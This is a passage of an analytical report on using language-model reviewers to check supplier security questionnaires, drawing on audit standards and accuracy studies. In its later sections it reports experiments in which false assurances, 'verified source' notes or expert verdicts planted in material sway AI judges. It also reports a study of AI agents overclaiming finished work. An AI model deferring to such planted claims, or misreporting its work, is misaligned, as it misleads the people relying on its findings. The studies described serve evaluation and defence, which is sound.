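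Performance on the contract task is also easier to measure. A firm can count how often the model finds a refund clause, but nobody has a complete list of what might matter in a year of board minutes. The FRC's imaginary firm considers building a more complex tool that might let the auditor skip reading the minutes. It doubts that current models would be consistent enough, and concludes that having the auditor read the minutes is a more efficient way to gain confidence. Those doubts date from March 2026, and a firm that tested newer models might decide differently.

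For questionnaires, an analyst usually opens the citations and signs off, which matches neither example. Unlike the auditor with the minutes, the analyst doesn't reread the whole file, and often nobody tests the supplier's systems afterwards. If analysts had to follow the board minutes example, the time savings that Apte estimated for reading documents would largely disappear.

It also matters what the tool replaces. In the contract example, auditors already tested only a sample, so the AI tool mainly changes which contracts they open. The FRC accepts a higher risk of deficient output if the overall audit risk is still lower than with the alternative procedures. By that reasoning, a team that could closely read only 100 of its 500 questionnaires may well gain by letting an AI reviewer choose the 100. But the example doesn't support opening only the flagged questionnaires if the team used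 to read all 500, because that removes a check. The FRC also doesn't treat the unselected contracts as cleared. In its example, the firm trains its auditors to watch for signs that those contracts are riskier than expected.

### When the respondent hands over someone else's document

The PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) update US rules for audits that use software to analyse electronic information. They revise AS 1105, on audit evidence, and AS 2301, on how auditors respond to risks. The changes apply to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so for companies that follow the calendar year, they first cover the 2026 accounts.

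The PCAOB states that the amendments do not address matters specific to AI, but some of them apply well to AI review. For instance, a procedure that an auditor uses for several purposes has to achieve each of them. An AI review that ranks suppliers sensibly by risk may still be too coarse to clear individual answers. The amendments also stress that information must be detailed enough to be relevant. A statement that a supplier encrypts "its systems" is weak evidence that it encrypts a particular set of backups.

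The change closest to questionnaire review is paragraph .10A of AS 1105. It covers electronic information that the audited company received from an outside source and passed to the auditor, such as purchase orders or payment records. Because the company could have altered this information, the auditor must find out where it came from and how the company received, stored and processed it. The auditor must then test either whether the company modified the information or the company's controls over handling it.

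Audit firms found this hard to apply. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), an American body that represents them, asked for a delay in its *Letter to the PCAOB Requesting Deferral of the Effective Date* (2025). It argued that the requirement "lacks sufficient clarity for successful implementation". The board responded with a *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025). It will not penalise an auditor for skipping the separate test if the auditor concludes that there is "no more than a remote possibility" of a modification that makes the information unreliable. That conclusion depends on the risk of error, the importance of the information to the audit and the results of other procedures.

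The board's staff illustrated this in *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information Provided by the Company* (2025):

- An auditor checks a large number of small expenses against PDF invoices. The risk is low, no single invoice matters much and the company stores the files as they arrive, so the auditor can skip the test.
- An auditor compares all settled revenue transactions with payment data from a bank. The company converts the data for its own accounting system, so the auditor has to compare a selection with the bank statements or test the company's controls.
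- A company supplies a file of tax rates. The auditor compares them with the rates on the tax authorities' websites as part of the normal work, and that is enough.

A supplier that forwards its own SOC 2 report is in the position of the audited company. The report contains an outside auditor's opinion, but the customer gets it from the supplier, which has the most to gain from hiding problems and could easily delete a page reporting, for example, unencrypted backups. The reasoning about invoices doesn't apply here, because each invoice supported only a small part of the total, while a single SOC 2 report may support fifty answers. For an important supplier, the customer could ask the audit firm to send the report directly, or to confirm its date, length and number of exceptions (cases in which a control failed its test).

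An AI reviewer can help a little by checking that no page numbers are missing and that the table of contents matches the text. But if it works only from extracted text, it may miss a broken digital signature or a pasted paragraph in a slightly different font.

Paragraph .10A covers what the company does to a document before the auditor receives it, but a document can already be worthless when it leaves its source. If DeepDelver's allegations are true, Delve's customers could have forwarded their reports exactly as the audit firms signed them, and a test for changes would have found none.

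A proposed international rule covers this gap better. In August, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB, 2026) released drafts of three revised standards, including ISA 500 on audit evidence. Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, summarises them in *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026). Auditors would have to evaluate whether information is reliable, while the current standard only requires them to consider it. The draft lists five attributes of reliability: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. A report from a careless audit firm, for example, can be authentic without being credible. Auditors would choose the attributes that matter for their purpose, and they wouldn't have to consider the authenticity of every record.

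Under another of the drafts, for ISA 330, auditors must not design their procedures in a way that favours corroborating evidence or excludes contradictory evidence, according to the AUASB. An AI reviewer told to "find the evidence for this answer" is biased towards corroborating evidence, and searching for passages that resemble the answer makes the bias worse. Adding a second instruction to look for anything that contradicts the answer or limits its scope would take very little extra work.

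### Is an AI reviewer like a specialist or an internal auditor?

Auditors have older rules for relying on people. They may use the work of a specialist, such as an actuary who values pension obligations, under ISA 620 and the PCAOB's AS 1210, and the work of a client's internal auditors under ISA 610 and AS 2605. In both cases, the auditor assesses the person's competence and objectivity and then evaluates the work. ISA 610 also requires the auditor to re-perform some of the internal auditors' work, and to do more of the work personally where it involves more judgement or higher risk. The auditor remains responsible for the opinion.

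Strictly speaking, none of this applies to software. The IAASB's drafts use the term "technological tools", which the AUASB links to the technological resources in a firm's quality management. But an organisation deciding how far to rely on an AI reviewer can still try the three tests on it.

Credentials are weaker evidence of competence for a language model than for a person. An actuary who has passed the exams and valued forty pension schemes can probably value another. A language model with excellent exam results may still overlook a qualification deep in a long document, and the vendor may replace the model next month. The FRC's approach of certifying a tool for one use, and reconsidering after material changes, in effect assesses competence task by task.

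The objectivity rule is meant to find out whether something other than the evidence pushes the conclusions in one direction. This can happen with software, even though the software itself has no financial interest in the outcome. A vendor that sells time savings has a reason to keep the number of flags down, and the manager who sets the threshold may have a backlog to clear. The same model may even have drafted the answers it now reviews. An organisation can check for bias by counting the errors in each direction to see whether most run one way.

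Re-performance is the audit procedure that applies best to AI review. A person reviews the same answers without seeing the model's findings, then compares the two sets of verdicts (a later section covers how many answers to sample). Running the same model again shows how random its findings are, but it doesn't count as re-performance because the model may well repeat its mistakes. Repeated mistakes are easier to trace than a tired analyst's one-off lapse, though. A model that misreads a certain phrase will probably misread it in other suppliers' files too, so a person who finds one error can use it to find dozens more.

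Unlike a specialist, who can refuse to sign and may lose a licence over bad work, an automated tool can't be held accountable, so whoever acts on its findings carries the whole responsibility. The FRC suggests building tools that explain their outputs, for example by showing the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This can help a person understand a finding, but the written reasoning may leave out what produced the result.

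### Why the standards set no error rate

None of these rules sets a minimum accuracy for a tool. The FRC's guidance repeatedly refers to "professional judgement", and leaves firms to use it in deciding how much confidence they need, what errors they tolerate and how much human review to do. The obvious objection is that this permits almost anything. If two firms found that the same tool missed a fifth of the risky contracts, one could release it and the other reject it, and both could cite the FRC.

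Practitioners have asked for more help, though not necessarily for a number. At roundtables with 243 participants, the IAASB (2026) heard that its quality management standards hold up well but that "greater practical clarity is needed". Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Unveils Draft Strategic Plan for 2026-2030, Seeks Public Feedback* reports that clear guidance on the practical use of technology and AI was also a theme of the comment letters the PCAOB received in 2026.

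Regulators have reasons for not being more specific. The FRC argues that how much confidence an auditor needs in a tool's output depends on how the auditor will use it and on what other procedures contribute. It also notes that many deficiencies are matters of quality, such as a summary with slightly wrong emphasis, and are hard to score as right or wrong. The PCAOB wants requirements that scale with risk and adapt as technology changes. The IAASB likewise describes its proposals as "principles-based rather than technology-specific" in *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework*.

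Current work is unlikely to produce a number either. The PCAOB updated its agenda on 1 October 2026, after its first public comment period on the subject (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*). The board's page *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* lists planned staff guidance on companies' and auditors' use of "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI, but no project for an AI standard. The board's amended quality control standard, QC 1000, takes effect on 15 December 2026.

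Comments on the international drafts close on the same day. The IAASB aims to finalise the standards in the last quarter of 2027, and they would apply about 18 months after approval, so from roughly mid-2029 (IAASB, 2026). The draft of ISA 500 has an appendix on technological tools, but its requirements remain general. In October 2026 the AICPA published a practice aid on AI, in which it warned auditors that AI can distort evidence and judgement unless firms strengthen controls, supervision and scepticism, according to *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026).

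The regulators have good reasons not to impose the same number on every firm, but these are much weaker reasons for a firm to have no number at all. The FRC's contract example needs a score threshold and a measured accuracy, and somebody has to decide whether that accuracy is good enough. A regulator could leave this decision to firms and still require each of them to write down its tolerable error rate, the highest error rate at which it would still rely on the findings. A questionnaire team can do this without waiting for a regulator, and should do it before the test results arrive, because a 10% miss rate tends to look more acceptable once the company has paid for the software.

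## How accurate are language models at reviewing compliance answers?

Suppose 50 suppliers each answer 200 questions, and 500 of the 10,000 answers hide a real problem. An AI reviewer with a recall of 85% reads them all and wrongly flags 5% of the sound answers. These numbers are invented, and later sections reuse them. For simplicity, every problem in the example leaves some trace in the file.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
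|---|---|---|---|
| Real problem | 425 | 75 | 500 |
| Sound answer | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 900 | 9,100 | 10,000 |

Only 425 of the 900 flags are correct, or 47%, a share researchers call precision. The AI reviewer wrongly flags just one in twenty sound answers, but there are nineteen times as many sound answers as problems, so false flags outnumber correct ones. The clearances look much better, with 75 missed problems among 9,100, or 0.8%.

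Overall accuracy is the share of all findings that are right:

accuracy = (425 + 9,025) / 10,000 = 94.5%

A system that cleared every answer without reading it would be 95% accurate. The AI reviewer is slightly less accurate than that, even though it finds 425 problems and such a system would find none.

The next table keeps the AI reviewer the same and changes only the base rate, the share of answers that have a problem.

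| Base rate | Flags that are right | Miss rate among clearances | Accuracy | Accuracy of clearing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 0.2% | 94.9% | 99% |
| 5% | 47% | 0.8% | 94.5% | 95% |
| 20% | 81% | 3.8% | 93% | 80% |
| 40% | 92% | 9.5% | 91% | 60% |

When suppliers are careful, nearly every clearance is right, but most flags are false. Most flags are right when suppliers are careless, but almost one clearance in ten is wrong. A low miss rate among clearances may therefore reflect the suppliers' care more than the AI reviewer's accuracy. In practice, recall would probably change too, because the few problems careful suppliers leave are likely to be harder to spot.

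### The closest tests so far

In *CTRAG*, Roman, Rafferty and Devereux (2026) report the closest thing to a field test. Their system checks a company's documents against security and privacy controls, and they deployed it at one of the Big Four accounting firms. They tested it on 45 PDF documents from one company and 240 control questions, such as whether the incident procedures assign roles and responsibilities. Expert analysts had already marked each control as pass or fail.

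With plain instructions, GPT-4 recognised only 30% of the controls that the documents showed the company failing, even in its best setting. The team then added worked examples to the prompt, for instance to explain that a supplier can meet a control through its cloud provider, and counted every "no evidence" verdict as a failure. Recall rose to 85%, and 72% of the flags were right. The two recall figures aren't strictly comparable, because the second also covers controls that the documents didn't address. But any buyer can count "no evidence" verdicts as failures at no cost.

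The published percentages imply 75 failures among 183 items. On that reading, 11 of the 94 items the system cleared, or about 12%, had problems. It also wrongly flagged 25 of the 108 sound items, or 23%. If it caught problems and wrongly flagged sound items at the same rates on the 10,000 answers above, where only 5% have a problem, it would raise about 2,600 flags, and only 16% of them would be right.

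The 85% may also be too high for a new supplier, because the team wrote its examples after studying the system's mistakes and seems to have held back no separate controls for the final test. Current models might do better, since they are far more capable than GPT-4, which dates from 2023. But a newer model doesn't guarantee a better result. GPT-4o, released a year after GPT-4, reached a recall of only 77% in the same system.

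The other close test, in *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (Pinto, Labaki and Miani, 2026), used 18 invented supplier answers to a questionnaire, one for each of the CIS Controls, a widely used list of security measures from the Center for Internet Security. The researchers modelled the answers on real assessments, so most were positive, with an occasional weakness. Fifty professionals and five 2025 models (ChatGPT 5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 4 Scout) rated the risk of each answer from 0 to 10.

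The models gave an average rating of 1.94, and the people gave 3.60. Senior and expert staff were even more worried, at 3.87. Yet the models ordered the answers much as the people did, with a correlation of 0.81, where 1 would be perfect. A model could therefore be decent at sorting answers for review but far too lenient at clearing them. If a company flagged every answer rated 3 or higher, it would flag 17 of the 18 answers using the people's average ratings and 2 using Claude Opus 4.1's.

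The gap between people's ratings and the models' doesn't show that the models were wrong. The supplier is fictional, so there is no correct rating, and only 21 of the 50 people worked in information security. The 50 people also disagreed with each other by more than that gap, as their ratings of an answer typically varied by about 2.4 points around the average.

### Which parts of the work are hard

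Both tests mix several tasks, and models are much better at some than others. The easiest is finding a stated fact. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) compared language models with older software at checking whether privacy policies contain the disclosures EU law requires. The best combination of model and prompt scored 94% on F1, a measure that combines recall and precision.

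Comparing a text with a requirement is harder to do and harder to test. In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) gave five open models cases from 20 areas of regulation and platform policy, each with the rule that applied. Four of the models judged 90–92% of the cases correctly. When the team deleted the rule and asked again, only about 5% of the verdicts across all five models changed, and the accuracy of those four stayed within 4 percentage points of the original. Replacing the rule with one from an unrelated area changed only 8% of the verdicts.

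Sadhu and colleagues don't conclude that the models ignore rules, because most of the cases could be judged from general knowledge, and where deleting the rule turned a right verdict into a wrong one, the models had been following it closely. But a buyer often sends a questionnaire because its requirements go beyond common sense. Risk Ledger's encryption test, for instance, covers metadata as well as customer data. A model that only recognises encryption as good practice could approve the payroll company's answer without applying the metadata requirement, and a benchmark full of easy cases wouldn't reveal the problem. The models in this study are small or mid-sized and date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. A buyer can repeat the experiment on a newer model by removing the requirement from the prompt and seeing how many findings change.

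Small models sometimes confuse the policy under review with the requirement it is being checked against. *ReCon* (Negi, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that run on an ordinary computer, an option that appeals to companies that don't want to send confidential policies to a cloud service. One, Gemma 3n, reported that a policy mentioned data masking when only the requirement in the prompt did.

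Noticing that something is missing is harder still. *Breaking Bureaucracy* (2026) tested open models on contracts paired with statements, where the model has to decide whether the contract supports the statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. The results for Gemma-4 E4B, a small model from this year, show the difference within a single test:

| What the contract does | Statements | Correct verdict | Wrongly called "supported" |
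|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the statement | 968 | 93% | – |
| Contradicts it | 220 | 66% | 24% |
| Doesn't mention it | about 903 | 57% | 32% |

In questionnaire review, the last column would represent missed problems. If an attachment doesn't mention backups but the model reads it as supporting the claim that backups are encrypted, the model clears the answer. A larger version of the model made this mistake about half as often, on roughly 16% of the statements the documents didn't mention.

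*AbsenceBench* (2025) found the same weakness in an earlier generation of models. The models did poorly at identifying passages removed from a text, especially when only a few were missing. Marking each gap with a placeholder helped a lot. The proposed explanation is that a model works by attending to pieces of text, and a gap contains no text to attend to. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) applies this to AI-written clinical notes, where a second model looks for errors. A panel checked the reported errors and confirmed 32% of those about wrong doses, but only 6% of those about omissions.

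The model did better on the clinical notes when the prompt had it check for each item on a list instead of looking for gaps in general. This is a good reason to have an AI reviewer report separately on each part of a requirement, though that can't help with an item that nobody listed.

The hardest task is judging whether the evidence is good enough. *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment* (Saha and Shukla, 2026) tested eight models on the real security policies of two organisations, some 750 pages in all. For each of 1,007 controls from a US government catalogue, the models had to judge whether the policies covered it fully, partly or not at all. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, agreed with the experts on 91% of controls at the first organisation and 85% at the second. Four small open models agreed on between 35% and 71%. When the stronger models made mistakes, they mostly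 chose a neighbouring label, such as "fully covered" when the policy requires access reviews but doesn't say who carries them out.

The procedure mattered as much as the model. When Saha and Shukla gave the same model the policies and the control without first searching for relevant passages, it got only 55% and 52% right. It reached about 70% when they added the search but asked for the verdict, gaps and recommendations in one step. Asking for the verdict first and the gaps afterwards produced the rest of the gain. A buyer who knows which model a vendor's product uses therefore knows only part of what determines its accuracy.

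Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *AIReg-Bench*, tested a more legal kind of judgement. They used a language model to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems. Three legal experts then rated how likely each system was to comply with a particular article of the EU's AI Act, on a scale from 1 to 5. The best of ten models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' median rating on all but 7 excerpts. But o3 mini was more generous than the experts on 54% of the excerpts and stricter on only 2%. Asking another lenient model, GPT-4o, to be harsh and critical reduced its bias but made its ratings less accurate in other respects. The ranking of models is now out of date, but the results show that a model can agree fairly well with experts overall and still make nearly all its errors by being too generous, which leads to missed problems.

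All these tests specify what the model should judge. The work is probably harder when the model has to identify possible problems itself. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) includes a test in which models read one clause of a Japanese contract and list the risks for their client. Each clause has a checklist of three to six points, based on official commentary that lawyers supervised. A version of the paper's own model, specialised in Japanese law and adapted to contracts, covered only 24% of those points. The model is lightweight, and it may also have listed valid risks that weren't on the checklist, for which the test gives no credit. Even so, a buyer shouldn't expect the instruction "review this answer for problems" to work as well as a precise requirement.

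### How accurate are people?

Most of these studies show how often people disagree but not how often they are wrong, because they treat human judgement as the right answer. Saha and Shukla had two experienced security researchers label every control separately before settling their differences. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.76 for the first organisation and 0.71 for the second. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Given how common each label was, these values mean the researchers agreed on roughly 86% and 82% of controls.

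From this we can estimate how a single expert would have scored. If the final label always matched one of the two experts' views, the average expert was right on about 93% of controls at the first organisation and 91% at the second. The best model was right on 91% and 85%, so by this rough estimate it came close to an expert at the first organisation but fell clearly short at the second. The comparison favours the experts, because their own opinions determined the final labels. The model also dates from 2024, so the gap may well have closed since.

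In Marino and colleagues' study, the lawyers agreed with one another only moderately, scoring 0.651 on a scale similar to kappa. For one credit scoring system, the three ratings were 1, 5 and 5. One of the six lawyers leaned strongly toward strict ratings and another toward lenient ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's kappa of 0.863 is higher, but it doesn't show that the model judges better than a lawyer, because it measures agreement with the median of three people's ratings, which cancels out some of their individual quirks.

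The experts in these studies were also setting a standard for others to use, so they probably took care. An analyst reviewing the eleventh questionnaire of the week may be less accurate. Nobody seems to have checked ordinary reviewers' accuracy against inspections of the suppliers' systems, so claims that AI is "as good as a human analyst" compare it with an unknown level of accuracy.

### When the same model reads the same answer twice

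Pinto and colleagues ran each model five times and describe the ratings as consistent, but they give no figures for the variation. Research on language models as judges, where a model grades other models' work, provides better numbers. This resembles questionnaire review in that the model reads a text, compares it with criteria and gives a verdict.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) has the most useful result for a recent model. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed 774 incomplete pieces of work by AI agents and judged whether the agent had admitted the gap, kept quiet about it or claimed to have finished. Eight runs on identical input gave the same verdict in 91% of cases, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. If questionnaire findings were equally stable, about 230 of the 10,000 in the example would differ from the model's usual verdict, three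 times the number of missed problems.

Other models varied more. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 50 pairs of responses ten times each, with its randomness set to zero, and gave the same verdict all ten times on only 80% of the pairs. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a judge called Luna repeated its verdict on 71 of 82 items.

Verdicts tend to change between runs on close calls. Most of the changes in Opus 4.8's verdicts concerned whether an agent had claimed to be finished or had only failed to mention the gap. Repeating the review is therefore a simple way to find borderline answers, though settling them by majority vote can take many runs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that it took an average of 11 runs for the majority to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50 runs.

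A model can give the same verdict repeatedly and still be wrong. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), models chose the better of two responses. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, was among the most repeatable judges, yet it changed its verdict in 19% of cases on one test and 37% on another when the two responses swapped places. Claude Opus 4.6 changed its verdict in 4% and 2% of cases on the same tests. A questionnaire team could run a similar check by changing something that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as the order of the attachments.

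### What a second model adds

A different model might reveal consistent mistakes that rerunning the same model doesn't. Suppose a second AI reviewer with the same recall and false-flag rate reads the 10,000 answers, and the company flags any answer that either reviewer flags. If their errors were independent, both would miss about 11 of the 500 problems (15% × 15%), compared with 75 for one reviewer alone.

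Different models' errors are unlikely to be independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The models' majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a user would have to be able to tell which model was right to benefit from this.

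Buying from a different company doesn't fully solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more errors, and that some models with no known connection gave nearly identical wrong answers. In a small exploratory test, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared four models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 46 difficult questions, and all four got six of them wrong.

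The 87% doesn't apply directly to questionnaires. A finding is either a flag or a clearance, so two models that are both wrong about an answer necessarily agree. The more relevant figure is how often they are wrong about the same answers, which nobody seems to have published for questionnaire review. Suppose the second AI reviewer misses 60% of the problems that the first one missed and repeats 60% of its false flags. The company would then find 30 more problems, missing 45 instead of 75, but it would have to read 220 more flags, 1,120 instead of 900. That may be worthwhile, but 45 missed problems is still about four times the 11 predicted by simple multiplication.

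Flagging an answer when any model objects suits this work better than majority voting. In the Colombian test, the vote often overruled the model that was right. With questionnaires, a lone objection may come from the only model that detected the exception on page 63.

### What a seller's "95% accurate" leaves out

SecurityPal's *Everyone Measures AI Accuracy. We Measured What the Experts Did With It* (2026) says that every AI tool for answering security questionnaires reports a single accuracy figure, typically 90–95%, without explaining how it was measured. SecurityPal sells a service of this kind that also uses human experts, and it acknowledges that it has reported such a figure too. The article is about tools that write answers, but a figure for an AI reviewer would have the same gaps.

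In the 10,000-answer example, 95% accuracy means 500 errors. An AI reviewer could reach that figure by missing 500 problems and finding none, or by finding every problem and raising 500 false flags, which would waste some of the analysts' time.

Measured accuracy also depends on which documents the seller chose for the test. Negi and colleagues used three real sets of security policies, which certified auditors had checked against 93 controls. The first set met all 93, the second met 55 and the third met 21. A program that always answered "conforms" would be 100% accurate on the first set, 59% on the second and 23% on the third. Across all three it would score 61%, while Mistral, a model that read the policies, scored only 66%. The best model, Granite 4.1 8B, agreed with the auditors 81% of the time. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to conforming and non-conforming controls,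 was 75%.

An accuracy figure also doesn't show whether the errors have a common cause. SecurityPal describes a questionnaire that asked whether a service included any AI features. The tool wrongly answered "no", then got thirteen follow-up questions about AI security wrong too. Similarly, an AI reviewer that misreads one sentence about a supplier's hosting could misjudge every answer that depends on it. Ten errors about one supplier's backups are more serious than ten scattered over fifty suppliers, because they could lead the company to approve a supplier it should have rejected.

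Finally, the seller may have tested only one part of the product. *ComplianceNLP* (2026), which describes a system for finding gaps between regulations and a company's policies, reports an F1 of 87.7 before counting the errors that earlier steps pass on to later ones, but 83.4 when the whole system was run on 150 documents. A seller could also quote the best recall from one setting and the best precision from another. With a lower alert threshold, the same system caught 91% of complete gaps but raised more false alarms.

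A buyer can deal with most of this by asking for four counts from one test at one setting: correct flags, false flags, correct clearances and missed problems. It can use these to calculate recall and the rate of false flags, then apply both to its own estimate of how many answers have a problem. It should also ask who decided the correct verdicts and whether they saw anything beyond the file.

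## Can unsupported claims mislead an AI reviewer?

Companies that fill in questionnaires want to pass, but most accuracy tests don't reflect that incentive because they use policies written for staff, ordinary contracts or answers that researchers made up. An AI reviewer that does well on average may therefore do badly when a company confidently denies a real problem.

In the earlier example of 10,000 answers, the AI reviewer finds 425 of 500 problems. Suppose the respondent admits the weakness or answers vaguely in 400 of the 500 cases, and confidently denies a problem that an attachment reveals in the other 100. If the AI reviewer catches 95% of the admitted or vague problems and 45% of the denied ones, it finds 380 + 45 = 425, a recall of 85%. Now suppose respondents start using software that makes every answer sound confident, so that 100 problems are admitted or vague and 400 are denied.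 The same AI reviewer finds 95 + 180 = 275 problems, and its recall drops to 55%.

These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the gap on real questionnaires. Experiments in related fields suggest that the gap exists, though its size depends a lot on the model and on what else the model can read.

### Why a false assurance does more harm than a false alarm

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked 11 model configurations from four vendors whether pieces of C and C++ code contained a security flaw. The code came in 916 pairs, each with a flawed version and a repaired version. The models also received notes from an analysis program, some of which the researchers had falsified. A false assurance claimed that a missing safety check was present and cited a line without one. A false alarm claimed that an existing check was missing. For comparison, the models reviewed the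 same code with true notes about the same operations.

The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the flaws when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances. Liu and Gao repeated the test on seven other models, and four of them lost between 13 and 19 percentage points. On average, false assurances moved the seven models' verdicts towards "safe" by 11 points. False alarms didn't significantly lower the accuracy of any configuration, and deepseek-chat did better with them, correctly clearing 79% of the repaired code instead of 67%.

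The models' written answers suggest why the effect was so lopsided. When a note claimed that a check was missing, the models usually went to the line, found the check and dismissed the note. But when a note claimed that a check was present, they often repeated the claim as fact and moved on. Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it in a separate step to check each note against the code, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so it was mostly capable of disputing both.

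Nearly every questionnaire answer is an assurance. "We encrypt all customer data at rest" gives a model the same reason to stop looking as a note about a safety check does. But the models could have refuted every false note using the code they were given, whereas a supplier's file may contain nothing that contradicts a false answer. Liu and Gao's prompt also described the analysis as exact, while a model might be warier of a supplier with a contract to win.

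Telling the models to be careful didn't reliably help. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's detection rate from 64% to 82% on the original code, but only from 38% to 45% on new code, which could be due to chance. A vendor whose prompt tells the model to be sceptical should therefore be able to show that the prompt works on documents that weren't used to develop it. A separate check worked better than rewording. In one request, the model checked each note against the code and quoted the line that decided the result. The main review then received the notes and a list of those the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs with false assurances, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate from 54% to 66%. The rate for a second model, qwen-plus, rose from 78% to 84%, which could also be due to chance.

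### When the claim comes with authority

AI developers try to train models out of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user says. But a supplier isn't the user of the AI reviewer, and its claims arrive in documents. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions and added a note that credited a wrong answer to a "verified source". In seven of the models, the note overturned between 45% and 88% of the answers that had been correct without it. For most models, it had a larger effect than a user who claimed to be an expert. A buyer therefore can't conclude from a model's resistance to flattery that it will resist an official-sounding document. (Submitted documents can also carry text aimed at the model itself, which an AI reviewer should treat as material to assess and never as instructions.)

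The trivia models could rely only on memory. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) asked four models to judge whether AI agents had completed their tasks, and let them check by opening files, running code and querying databases. The researchers then told the models, in one added sentence, that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached a confident verdict. The expert's verdict was always the opposite of the one the model had given without that sentence.

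That sentence overturned 11% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts and 38% of Claude Opus 4.7's. The rates for the two open models, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, were 24% and 28%. In one case the model confirmed that all 200 customer records had reached a new database, then failed the work anyway because it deferred to the expert. In between two thirds and three quarters of the Claude models' harmful reversals, the model had likewise reached the right conclusion before deferring to the expert. An AI reviewer of a questionnaire could therefore read page 63 about the unencrypted backups, understand it and still clear the answer because the supplier mentions an expert's approval. The risk may be smaller than these rates suggest, because in a related test the claim had little more than half as much effect when it appeared in the material under review instead of in the model's instructions.

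Brown and colleagues also found that false claims of failure did more damage than false claims of success on four of their five sets of tasks, the reverse of Liu and Gao's result. The results may differ because some claims were more specific than others. A model can refute an alarm about one safety check by finding the check, but it can't easily refute an expert's claim that "some" requirements are unmet, since it can nearly always find something debatable. If specificity is the reason, a vague note from a colleague that a supplier "seems risky" could produce many false flags.

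Telling the model to ignore earlier verdicts can protect it from false claims, but can also prevent useful corrections. With a one-line instruction to do this, the false claim overturned 5% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts, compared with 18% without the instruction in a separate run of the experiment. The claim always contradicted the model's own verdict, so it was right whenever the model was wrong. It corrected 30% of the wrong verdicts without the instruction and 12% with it. Across the four models, about a third of the corrections happened because the claim prompted a check the model had skipped. In one case, the model looked up an archived copy of a web page it couldn't open and found that the agent had described the page wrongly. An instruction not to defer to a stated verdict applies to true and false claims alike, so it also removes a reason to check again.

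The instruction still helped overall in this experiment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right about 75% of the time without any claim. By a rough calculation, the claim would lower this to 69%, and the instruction would bring it back to about 74%. For questionnaires, whether the instruction helps depends on whose claims the model ignores. A supplier's statement that it "passed a full review" is seldom a useful correction, but an explanation that its cloud provider handles the backups may be, and so may a specialist's note from last year's assessment.

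Deleting conclusions before the model sees them involves a similar trade-off. In *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026), six AI agents handled a shipment in turn and filed reports, and another model had to identify the step where an error had entered. When none of the reports blamed the right step, the model found it in only 4% of cases, compared with 60% when it worked from the underlying documents. Deleting the reports' conclusions but keeping their observations raised the 4% to 45%. When a report had blamed the right step, the same deletion lowered accuracy from 71% to 56%. At these rates, deleting conclusions improves overall accuracy only if more than about 26% of them are wrong. Most suppliers' answers are probably wrong less often than that, but a team that fears missed problems much more than false flags might accept the lower overall accuracy.

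### An auditor's assistant and a sales assistant

A supplier may also dispute a flag without sending anything new, and a manager with a backlog may want it removed. In *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, Wang (2026) tested how nine current models respond to such challenges when they act for an auditor. Six were commercial models from the GPT-6 and Claude 5.5 families, and three were open models small enough to run on a single graphics card.

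In one of the six cases, a manufacturer has set aside $850,000 for customers who may not pay, while the audit team expected $1.95 million. Management attributes half of the $1.1 million gap to each of two customers that it says have signed payment plans, but it provides documents for only one. The evidence therefore supports setting aside $1.4 million. The other cases have the same structure. Wang did not tell the models how to treat an undocumented explanation.

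The models' first estimates credited only the documented half of management's explanation in 371 of 432 trials. In 36 trials they accepted the whole explanation, which in a questionnaire review would mean missing a problem, and in 23 they rejected even the documented half. The larger commercial models almost never made either mistake. Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted the whole explanation in 8 of its 48 trials, Gemma 4 31B in 10 and Granite 4.2 30B in 16.

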